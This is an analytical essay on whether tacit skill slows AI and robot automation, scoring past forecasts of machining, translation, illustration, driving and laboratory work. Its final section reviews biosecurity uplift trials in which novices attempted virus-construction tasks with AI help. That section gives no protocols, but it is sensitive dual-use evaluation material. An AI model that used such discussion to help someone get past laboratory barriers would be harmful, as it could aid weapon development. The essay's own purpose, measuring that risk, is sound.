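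Hardware matters more before and after the cut than during it. A machine tool already moves a cutter more precisely than any person could, but a robot that loads it has to brush away chips, seat the metal squarely and tighten the clamp by the right amount. The robot also has to be reliable, because failing one time in ten may wreck the cutter, whereas someone can simply refold a shirt that a robot folds badly.

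Small batches can make automation uneconomic even where a machine is capable. The labour needed for each part is

*t* = *s* / *n* + *r*

where *s* is the time spent on programming and setting up, *n* is the number of parts in the batch and *r* is the time each part needs afterwards. Suppose setting up takes a machinist 3 hours and each part then needs 10 minutes of attention. For a batch of ten, that is 18 + 10, or 28 minutes a part. A robot might remove the last 10 minutes, but if it takes 20 hours to prepare for the job, it adds 2 hours to each part. Spread over 10,000 parts, the same preparation adds about 7 seconds. Faster programming, which vendors such as CloudNC promise, therefore helps small workshops more than a robot that takes days to teach.

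Costly trials and small batches seem to explain more of machining's resistance to AI than tacitness alone does. Data is also scarce because each new part is slightly different and nobody can afford to practise on it thousands of times, and tacitness adds to the shortage. Another obstacle, suggested by the mistake with the clamped hole, is that current language models reason poorly about space even when the necessary facts are explicit.

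### Machinists' jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted nearly 480,000 machinists and tool and die makers in 2014 and about 355,000 in 2024, a fall of roughly a quarter. The bureau expects a slight further decline by 2034, though employers will still need to replace many people who retire. Most of the fall since 2014 came before any language model could plan how to machine a part, so AI planning can't have been the main cause.

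Some of the fall may be due to reclassification, because the bureau counts operators of computer-controlled machine tools as a separate occupation. The rest could reflect better machine tools, imports or factory closures during the pandemic. Like the figures for bakers, these are poor evidence about the skill itself, but a sceptic who expected the skill to protect employment would have been wrong.

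Employers nevertheless complain of a shortage. American Machinist reports that the trade has too little experienced talent and warns shops against using AI as a reason to hire fewer beginners. In the 1970s Noble heard managers justify numerical control by saying that skilled machinists would soon retire, and he asked why firms had shortened or abolished the apprenticeships that would have trained their replacements. Employment can fall during a shortage if firms train too few people or don't pay enough to attract them.

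### Separating tacit skill from missing data

Adjusting a cut as it happens would make a good test, because machinists find it hard to explain and sensors can record much of what they respond to. Researchers could fit milling machines in 50 workshops with microphones, vibration sensors and force sensors, and record each time a machinist changed the cutting speed or an offset. They would train three systems, on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of these decisions. Programmers would build a fourth from the best rules the machinists could write down.

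All four systems would then control cuts in cheap aluminium at workshops that had supplied no training data, using tools worn to different degrees. Skilled machinists would make the same parts at the machine. Others would control the cut from another room using only the sensor signals, played through headphones and shown on a screen. Inspectors who didn't know who or what had controlled each cut would measure the parts.

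Suppose the machinists in the other room did nearly as well as those at the machine, which would show that the signals contain enough information for the job. If the learning systems improved steadily with more recordings and approached the machinists' performance, while the written rules stayed well behind, the obstacle would have been missing data. If systems trained on 100,000 decisions did hardly better than those trained on 1,000, the sceptics would have much better evidence that something about the skill itself makes it hard to learn from examples.

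If the machinists in the other room also did badly, the sensors would be missing something that people at the machine can feel or see, so a system's failure would be little evidence of whether the skill is tacit. If the written rules did as well as the machinists, the skill would be less tacit than the machinists had thought.

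## How forecasts of manual and mental tasks compare with what happened

Hinton was too confident about radiology and Vitor was too doubtful about image models, but anyone can find a failed forecast to suit an argument. Many predictions made at once are better evidence, because nobody could select them by how they turned out. Two Oxford academics, several thousand AI researchers and a sceptical roboticist have all made such predictions about both manual and mental work.

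### Seventy labelled jobs

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how likely it was that each of 702 American occupations could be automated. With other machine-learning researchers, they read official job descriptions and labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

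To extend these labels to the other occupations, they relied on three bottlenecks, which are abilities they expected machines to lack for some time. They used nine ratings from the O\*NET database as proxies: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces for perception and manipulation; originality and knowledge of the fine arts for creativity; and negotiation, persuasion, caring for others and sensitivity to their reactions for social intelligence.

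A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier then gave similar probabilities to occupations with similar ratings. In a simplified version, each labelled occupation has a weight of

*e*^(−*d*²/2)

where *d* measures how far its ratings are from those of the new occupation. Suppose the new occupation is at distance 1 from a job labelled 1 and distance 2 from a job labelled 0. The weights are 0.607 and 0.135, so the estimate is 0.607 / 0.742, or about 82 per cent. This figure means that the occupation resembles jobs the researchers thought automatable. It doesn't draw on any record of which jobs machines had taken over, so if the researchers' labels were wrong, the program would spread their mistakes.

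Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what would be technically possible and did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost, though people often repeat the figure as a forecast of job losses.

| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | What machines could do by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
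| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | Haul freight on some highway routes, but not secure or unload it |
| Machinists | 65% | Cut parts from a program and plan some simple ones, but not handle varied set-ups |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Match professionals on much ordinary prose in major languages |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4% | Make digital pictures that people struggle to tell from human work, but not carve or restore |

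These probabilities put the jobs in nearly the wrong order if each is judged by its central skill. Machines have come closest to matching people in written translation and digital illustration, which had the two lowest probabilities. Artists presumably scored low because their work is rated highly for originality. A machinist's job needs dexterity but little originality or persuasion, so two of the three bottlenecks hardly applied.

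So far, the four forecasts have done worse than answering 50 per cent every time, but how much worse depends on what "automatable" means. A rough grade is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the job was automated and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. If a machine must do every task in the job, as the labels required, none of the four jobs counts as automated and the forecasts score 0.30. If it need only do the main task to a professional standard in some settings, all except machining count and the forecasts score 0.44. Four occupations are too few to prove much, and Frey and Osborne's two decades run until 2033. A different four could score much better if they included telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne gave 99 per cent.

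Frey and Osborne's claim that perception and manipulation would be a bottleneck to automation has held up better than their similar claim about creativity. In their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, they expected automated workers in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes or offices, because the latter are less orderly. Amazon's warehouse robots fit that prediction.

### Frey and Osborne's second look

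Ten years after *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne revisited the subject in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, they now thought remote jobs were more likely to be automated and expected skill at communicating in person to become more valuable. This was a narrower claim than their original one, which treated persuasion of any kind as hard to automate. They expected firms to keep people checking AI's work because it still produced made-up information, and to be slow to use it where mistakes have serious consequences.

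They still considered creative jobs less prone to automation, but warned that artists and writers might face more competition and lower pay. Many illustrators report losing work or bargaining power, so for them the warning has proved more accurate than the reassurance.

Frey still considered creativity a bottleneck to automation because a machine needs something to optimise. He told Fortune (2023) that AI suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because nobody can specify in advance what an entirely new work should be. Mathematics has since provided a counterexample to his conclusion but not to his reason, because a computer can check a new proof of an open problem, which gives the machine something to optimise. Frey's argument still has some force for novels, which can't be checked in this way.

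### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do particular tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and covered 39 tasks. Each respondent considered four tasks, so each task drew about 250 estimates.

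In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible by each of three fixed dates. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The predicted year is when the average reaches 50 per cent. For example, if one person's curve gives a task an 80 per cent chance by 2030 and another's gives it 20 per cent, the predicted year is 2030.

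The table compares eight forecasts from the 2016 survey with the first convincing demonstration of each task.

| Task and standard | Predicted | Achieved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex turned descriptions into working code |
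| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual | 2024 | About 2023 | GPT-4 did so in most major languages |
| Write a history essay worth a high school grade | 2026 | 2023 | GPT-4 earned the top mark in an American history exam that includes essays |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 |
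| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | Honor's humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human record |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as typical shop staff | 2022 | Not clearly | Physical Intelligence's robots fold laundry, but the company compared them with earlier versions, not with shop staff |
| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose hardware | 2024 | Not clearly | Robot arms have built small designs from standard bricks |

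All five mental tasks arrived earlier than forecast, four of them by three years or less. Both tasks that need hands are late. Running doesn't fit a simple contrast between physical and mental tasks, and the difficulty seems to lie more in using hands than in moving the body. A robot can practise running in simulation, and running doesn't require it to handle limp cloth or press small bricks together.

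The sizes of the errors are harder to compare because, in 2026, a task predicted for 2050 can already be 24 years early, but a task predicted for 2022 can be at most four years late so far. This may partly explain why the error was large for the Putnam contest and small for laundry and Lego.

Two questions that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 allow a cleaner comparison because they came from the same survey. Respondents expected it to take 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and 27 years before one could solve a famous open problem in mathematics without help. AI solved a famous problem within three years, but no robot is known to have wired a house unaided.

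Wiring also fits poorly with the idea that tacit skill limits what machines can do. Electricians have some tacit skill, but written codes set out much of what they must do. Mathematicians often cannot explain why they expect an approach to work. Respondents would have made better forecasts by asking whether a task needed hands than by asking whether people could explain it.

When the surveyed researchers named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Science came next with 77, followed by health care, management and the arts. None of these five categories is mainly manual, though health care includes surgeons. The researchers may have overrated the difficulty of work like their own because they know its hard parts well and have never had to teach a machine a manual task such as threading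 a cable through a wall.

Respondents started to change their minds after ChatGPT appeared. Between 2022 and 2023, among those asked to name years, the forecast for a bestselling novel moved about six years closer and the forecast for automating AI research jobs moved about 22 years closer. Forecasts for laundry, Lego and truck driving moved by less than a year, but the shift was not limited to mental tasks, since the forecast for the running robot moved about three and a half years closer.

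### Eighteen months of faster progress

More recent forecasts of mental work have also mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

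| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

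Todd's forecasts for both tests were more bullish than most people's, but still far too low. He attributes this partly to expecting a recent speed-up to fade and partly to misreading low scores. On the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so adding two points a year greatly underestimates later progress.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

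Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicted AI taking over software development and then AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that progress on its numerical measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on total employment or economic output.

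All the measures in the table concern work done on a computer, or money earned from it, so they can't show whether people have also underestimated robots. The older forecasts for laundry and Lego overestimated them. But Todd's point about low scores could apply to robots too. If a robot's success rate on a task has just risen from 2 to 4 per cent, a forecaster who sees only two points of progress may underestimate how much it will improve next.

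### A sceptic's dated record

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts that robots can learn dexterity from videos, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. In many of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from summer 2026, updates the list.

| Prediction | Brooks's earliest date | His verdict in 2026 |
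|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door, in regular use | 2028 | Correct, called early because there has been no plausible demonstration |
| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, called early because no robot reliably does even one |
| A robot finds its way around almost any American home, as an expensive product | 2030 | Open, with no laboratory demonstration yet |
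| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Open |

By Brooks's reckoning, household robots have advanced no faster than he predicted, even though he was a sceptic. He now thinks he was too optimistic about robots that care for the elderly, because he had expected governments to pay for the basic research. Brooks has long experience of household robots, but he also runs a firm that makes warehouse robots, and the firm may gain if customers doubt other companies' humanoid robots.

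His forecast about conversation was too pessimistic. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2023 of an agent that could keep track of a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, although how well it could keep track of a long conversation is debatable.

A "no earlier than" prediction is also easy to get right, because it fails only if something happens too soon. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record until one of them happened. The end dates Brooks gave for a few items are more informative. For example, he expects dexterous hands by 2040, and adds "I hope!"

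Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis shows how much the verdict on a forecast can depend on who judges it. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major American city, even within a limited area, before 2032. Many people who have used Waymo in San Francisco would say that it already does this. Brooks leaves the prediction open, objecting that people can direct the cars remotely, and Waymo's passengers do sometimes have to walk to a suitable stopping place. But he has agreed to count services with remote help for another prediction, that 50 large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, which he is confident of getting right either way. If he applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, he would probably have to mark it wrong.

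### How much these scores can bear

The record contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Much the same technology writes essays, translates and produces computer code, so AI's ability to do all three earlier than forecast may reflect a single surprise about language models. The laundry and Lego tasks likewise depend on the same kind of robot hand.

The wording of a question can also change a forecast by more than the errors being measured. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who named a year for each probability gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. Combining both groups gives 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead of every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer.

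Turning survey answers into a single year requires further choices, which Adamczewski (2024) discusses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Grace and colleagues used curves that allow only positive waiting times, so even a task that machines could already do would get a future date. Some of the 2023 forecasts for essay writing and coding may therefore be later than the respondents expected.

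Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with people who had not replied and found no sign of a strong bias. Optimism alone would not explain the pattern, because it should also have made the forecasts for mathematics too early.

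Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a task is feasible. A laboratory might be able to build a Lego robot within a year but see no reason to, so the forecast could be right without anyone knowing. The 2016 survey's prediction that AI could write a New York Times bestseller by 2049 is hard to check for a similar reason. Sales depend on publicity and on whether readers mind that an AI wrote the book, so a model might already write well enough without any of its novels reaching the list.

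Whoever fills in the "achieved" column already knows the forecasts and can choose a lenient or strict demonstration to suit an argument. For example, someone who wanted laundry to look solved could count a robot that folds towels slowly. It would be fairer to give several judges a description of each system's performance, without the predicted dates, and ask whether it met the forecast's original wording. The judges would probably agree about the Putnam contest, because it is scored, but disagree about laundry.

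## How much a claim of tacit skill should move a forecast

Most claims about tacit skill are made in the middle of an argument, not in answer to a fixed survey question, so readers have to work out afterwards what would have proved them wrong. The table lists what would have disproved the main claims about translation, pictures, radiology, driving, machining and robot handling. It includes Hinton's forecast for contrast, because he argued that machines would soon learn what radiologists know from experience.

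| Who and when | Task | Standard implied | What happened | Was the stated reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Translating without human help | Approach a qualified translator, even on technical texts | Failed for ordinary prose in major languages | Half: translation takes knowledge of the world, but nobody had to write it all down |
| A machine operator quoted by Noble, 1979 | Correcting cuts as tools wear | None | Too vague to score | Partly: machines also lacked sensors |
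| Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003 | Medical diagnosis | None | Too vague to score | Partly: payment rules and rising demand also protect radiologists |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Turning left across traffic | None | Too vague to score: it held for 3 years or 16, depending on the standard | Half: the full rules are hard to write, but cars learnt much of the skill from recordings |
| Autor, 2014 | Driving past a detour or a police officer directing traffic | Without a person taking over | Held, at least on freeways | Doubtful: the rules are easy to state |
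| Autor, 2014 | Picking goods in a warehouse | Match a human picker | Failed for about three-quarters of item types at Amazon | No: the skill is as tacit as before |
| Autor, 2014 | Replacing a windshield | Do the technician's whole job | Held | Doubtful: varied cars and costly mistakes explain more |
| Hinton, 2016 (the opposite claim) | Reading scans | Beat radiologists within five or perhaps ten years | Failed for five years, nearly right for ten on some scans | Right about learning from examples, wrong about the job |
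| Brooks, 2018 | Handling things with dexterous robot hands | Hands on general sale, no earlier than 2030 | Open | Too early to tell |
| A Chinese game artist, 2022 | Composition, mood and narrative consistency in pictures | None | Too vague to score | Impossible to tell |
| Vitor, 2022 | Drawing what a complicated request describes | Three of five requests by June 2025 | Failed | Impossible to tell: the bet didn't test for a "world model" |

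All three of Autor's entries describe the technology of 2014, so scoring them as forecasts is a little unfair. Even where his claims held, it is doubtful that they held because the skills were tacit.

### Why the table gives no success rate

Without Hinton, ten claims remain. Four are too vague to score and one is still open. Of the other five, two have held and three have failed. That 40 per cent success rate means very little, and a longer list of the same kind would not make it more informative.

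People remember predictions that turned out wrong much better than ones that turned out right. Bar-Hillel's is famous largely because machines now translate so well. A plumber who said in 1995 that no machine would be fitting boilers by 2025 would have been right, but nobody would have had a reason to quote the prediction.

Some invented figures show how much selective retelling can matter. Suppose people made 1,000 claims of tacit skill in 2000, and 700 of them proved right. Writers later retell one in ten of the failures and one in a hundred of the successes. A reader would then find 30 failures and 7 successes, and conclude that such claims are right 19 per cent of the time instead of 70. Enthusiasts' forecasts are also retold selectively, and Hinton's is famous mainly because it was wrong.

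The claims have also had different amounts of time to fail, 64 years for Bar-Hillel's and 12 for the one about windshields. A claim that a machine will never do something can always be disproved later, so "held" only means that it has held so far.

People also often settle the standard for success after the event. Critics of Microsoft's translation system had good reasons to compare whole articles instead of single sentences, but they did so after the system had passed the easier test. Susskind, by contrast, was lenient when he counted restaurant tablets as machines that wait at tables. A judge with a different standard could reverse several verdicts in the table without getting any fact wrong.

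### What one claim is worth

A forecaster needs to know how often people make such claims about tasks that machines soon learn, and how often they make them about tasks that hold out. Nobody has measured either, so these figures are invented too. Imagine 200 tasks, of which machines will master half within ten years:

| | Machines master it | It holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners claim tacit skill | 60 | 80 |
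| Practitioners make no such claim | 40 | 20 |

Before hearing whether a practitioner makes the claim, the forecaster gives each task a 50 per cent chance of being mastered by machines. If a practitioner does make it, the task is one of the 140 in the first row. Machines master 60 of those, so the forecast drops to 60/140, or about 43 per cent.

The same sum works from any starting point if the forecaster uses odds:

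new odds = old odds × (share of falling tasks that attract the claim / share of resisting tasks that attract it)

Here the old odds are 1 to 1 and the fraction is 0.6/0.8, so the new odds are 3 to 4, which is again 43 per cent. The forecast moves so little because people make the claim about most tasks, whether or not AI later becomes able to do them. This seems realistic, since almost everyone who is good at a job knows more about it than they can say. To justify a drop from 50 to 10 per cent, the claim would have to be nine times as common among tasks AI remains unable to do as among tasks it becomes able to do.

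On these figures, a forecast should move more when practitioners make no claim of tacit skill than when they make one. If they say that a manual covers the whole job, the task belongs with the 60 in the second row, and the forecast rises to 67 per cent. But the forecaster has to ask them, because silence from practitioners nobody has asked is not evidence that the job needs no tacit skill.

A second claim adds less than it seems to. Two machinists' claims would together bring the forecast down to 36 per cent if they reached the same view independently, but should count as one if they both learnt the argument from the same trade magazine.

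Practitioners' descriptions of how they work are often more useful to a forecaster than their conclusions about what machines can do. Two machinists might both say that no robot will ever do their job. If one explains "I listen for chatter" and the other "I can feel when the clamp is about to mark the brass," the forecaster has more reason to believe the second, because a microphone could record chatter but few machines can detect what the second machinist feels.

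### What overconfidence costs

The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the result, shows why a forecaster shouldn't overreact to a confident expert. Suppose two people forecast whether a machine will learn a task by a certain date:

| Forecast | Score if it does | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The bolder sceptic, who forecasts 10 per cent, scores 0.15 better than the cautious one if the machine fails and 0.45 worse if it succeeds. On average, 10 per cent is therefore the better forecast only when the true chance of success is below 25 per cent. A forecaster who started at 50 per cent and then heard one master baker's claim should still be well above that.

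### Six questions to ask instead

A forecaster can usually learn more by asking about other features of a task than by asking whether it takes tacit skill. The cases suggest six features to ask about, each with one example where it helped machines and one where it held them back.

| Question | Helped machines | Held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Do records of the skill exist in bulk? | Published translations | Machinists' unwritten choices |
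| Can somebody score an attempt cheaply? | A game of Go | The voice of a translated novel |
| Can a machine practise safely? | Dropping a toothbrush in a warehouse | Removing a customer's windshield |
| How much does a rare mistake cost? | A picture with six fingers, which the user deletes | A car in a closed lane where people are working |
| Can people change the setting? | Shelves that come to the packer | A cracked 300-year-old painting |
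| Must the machine touch anything? | A digital illustration | A thin brass rod in a clamp |

These answers can't be added up into a score, because one bad answer can outweigh five good ones. Driverless cars have plenty of records and can practise in simulation, yet a few mistakes near road workers were enough to take Waymo off California's freeways. Answers can also change quickly. If a workshop fits microphones to its machines this year, its answer to the first question will be different by next year.

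The fourth and fifth questions often matter more for deployment than for capability, and none of the six is enough to forecast employment. Someone using them to predict the number of radiologists would overlook payment rules and the growing demand for scans.

### Moving a fragile sample

*Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports what scientists think about using AI in physical work, and many participants doubted that it could match their skills. One worked somewhere that had debated automating the placement of organoids under a microscope. Organoids are tiny, fragile lumps of living tissue grown to imitate an organ. The scientist said that if something falls on the ground during the work, a person realises that it is contaminated and thinks about changing gloves. For tasks like that, the scientist said, a human brain is "actually unmatchable".

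This claim about a craft can be turned into a forecast. By 31 December 2030, a robot will move 200 organoids from the dishes they grew in to a microscope, at an ordinary laboratory bench and without help. It will spoil no more of them than an experienced technician spoils when moving another 200. The test's organisers will also cause ten small accidents, such as a dropped tool, without warning the robot or the technician.

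Few laboratories record how their staff move organoids, so there are few examples to learn from. Scoring an attempt is fairly easy because a microscope image shows whether the tissue is intact, though contamination may take days to appear. Practice hurts nobody, but organoids can take weeks to grow, so a robot would probably have to start on something easier to replace, such as beads of gel. A rare mistake might ruin a batch of samples, which is expensive but not dangerous. The robot has to handle organoids gently, although it could draw them up in liquid instead of gripping them.

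The setting is the easiest thing to change. A laboratory could grow the organoids in a dish that goes straight under the microscope, so nobody has to move them. Laboratories are already adapting to machines in this way. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes automated laboratories where robots work day and night on problems such as better batteries and cancer treatments. Judging by the headline, people still fix the faults.

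These answers suggest a chance of about 30 per cent. Giving the scientist's doubt as much weight as in the invented example would lower that to 24 per cent. Both numbers are rough, so a reasonable range is 15 to 35 per cent. Robots have recently improved at packing and folding, and four years is a long time at the present pace, so the range shouldn't be lower. It shouldn't be higher either, because forecasts about robot hands have tended to be too early and the easy alternative leaves engineers with little reason to solve the harder problem. If the laboratory could choose its own dishes and nobody arranged any accidents, the range would be more like 75 to 90 per cent.

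A claim by another scientist in the same study deserves less weight. This scientist said that AI could draft small pieces of an experiment but couldn't plan a whole one, because it "cannot connect the different [lab] stations", and that planning depends on knowing the laboratory's layout from experience. Much of that is what Collins calls relational knowledge, because somebody could give the AI a floor plan and a list of what each machine does.

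Judgement about experiments may be harder to supply. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them for the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test is small, comes from a company in the field and treats the laboratory's own decision as correct. Still, even a robot with perfect manual skill would need a person or another system to decide what it should do.

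### Laboratory skill as a safeguard

People who assess the safety of AI also rely on a claim of tacit skill. They worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and one common reassurance is that laboratory work takes hands-on practice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge.

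Developers also test for this knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Every model scored above 63 per cent, which would put a person in the top fifth of experts with doctorates, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. Because somebody has already put the answers into words, these questions usefully test whether a model knows practical tips, but not whether it can help a beginner who lacks manual skill.

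Controlled trials test that more directly. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of biological laboratory work to carry out a common, harmless procedure. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of those with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the others. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about one time in four. The researchers call it a pilot study and draw no firm conclusion. An earlier version of the chatbot had repeatedly given volunteers wrong instructions, telling them to press red buttons that did not exist.

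*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models with the safety filters off. Scientists who did not know which group each participant was in judged the results.

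Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

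AI seems to help much more with work on a screen than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a similar gap among professional researchers, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

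A lack of manual skill is the obvious explanation for the novices' poor results, but the evidence for it is mixed. Both groups in the large trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. However, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, about four in five people in each group passed the warm-up task, which tested how precisely they could handle tiny amounts of liquid.

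The AI also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choices that people could make entirely on a computer, and many got them wrong. Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group went on to the practical part with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The original coding had counted 56 people as on the right track, which implied a success rate of only 21 per cent. The people who chose well may also have been better at the manual work, so the others might have succeeded less often even with a workable plan. Even so, part of what looked like missing manual skill was a mistake about explicit facts, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

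Some specialists think tacit skill offers weak reassurance. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that beginners learn at very different speeds. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. The distinction is useful, and the warm-up results fit it. But people who can do each step separately may still fail to do all of them in order, and about 19 in 20 participants did fail, despite having eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

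Some evidence also suggests that AI helps more than the large trial found. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates or details of the design, and keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. One of the large trial's authors, in reflections published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), warns that such trials may understate what AI can do because many people are slow to learn how to use it. For instance, 40 per cent of participants never showed the models a picture.

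Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them. In Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecasts were:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who have the skill themselves, made the least accurate forecasts, expecting novices to find the work much easier than it was. A baker who thinks nobody else could manage makes the opposite mistake. People who have practised something for years may forget how much they had to learn, as one would expect if the skill had become tacit. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

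"Novices lack the hands-on skill" is too vague to be useful in a safety assessment. The trial supports the narrower claim that about one novice in twenty completed this work within eight weeks using the AI of mid-2025. It provides little evidence about people with some training or about later models. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

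Those forecasts may be too low. If better advice had let everyone who requested materials start the practical part with a workable plan, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, the number completing that task would have roughly doubled, from 12 to about 25. With the other tasks unchanged, the share completing all three might have risen from 5 to about 10 per cent. This estimate probably overstates how well the people who chose badly would have done, but it leaves out any improvement in the AI's help with the other tasks. If the study were repeated in 2027 with the best models of late 2026, 5 to 15 per cent seems a reasonable range for the share completing all three.
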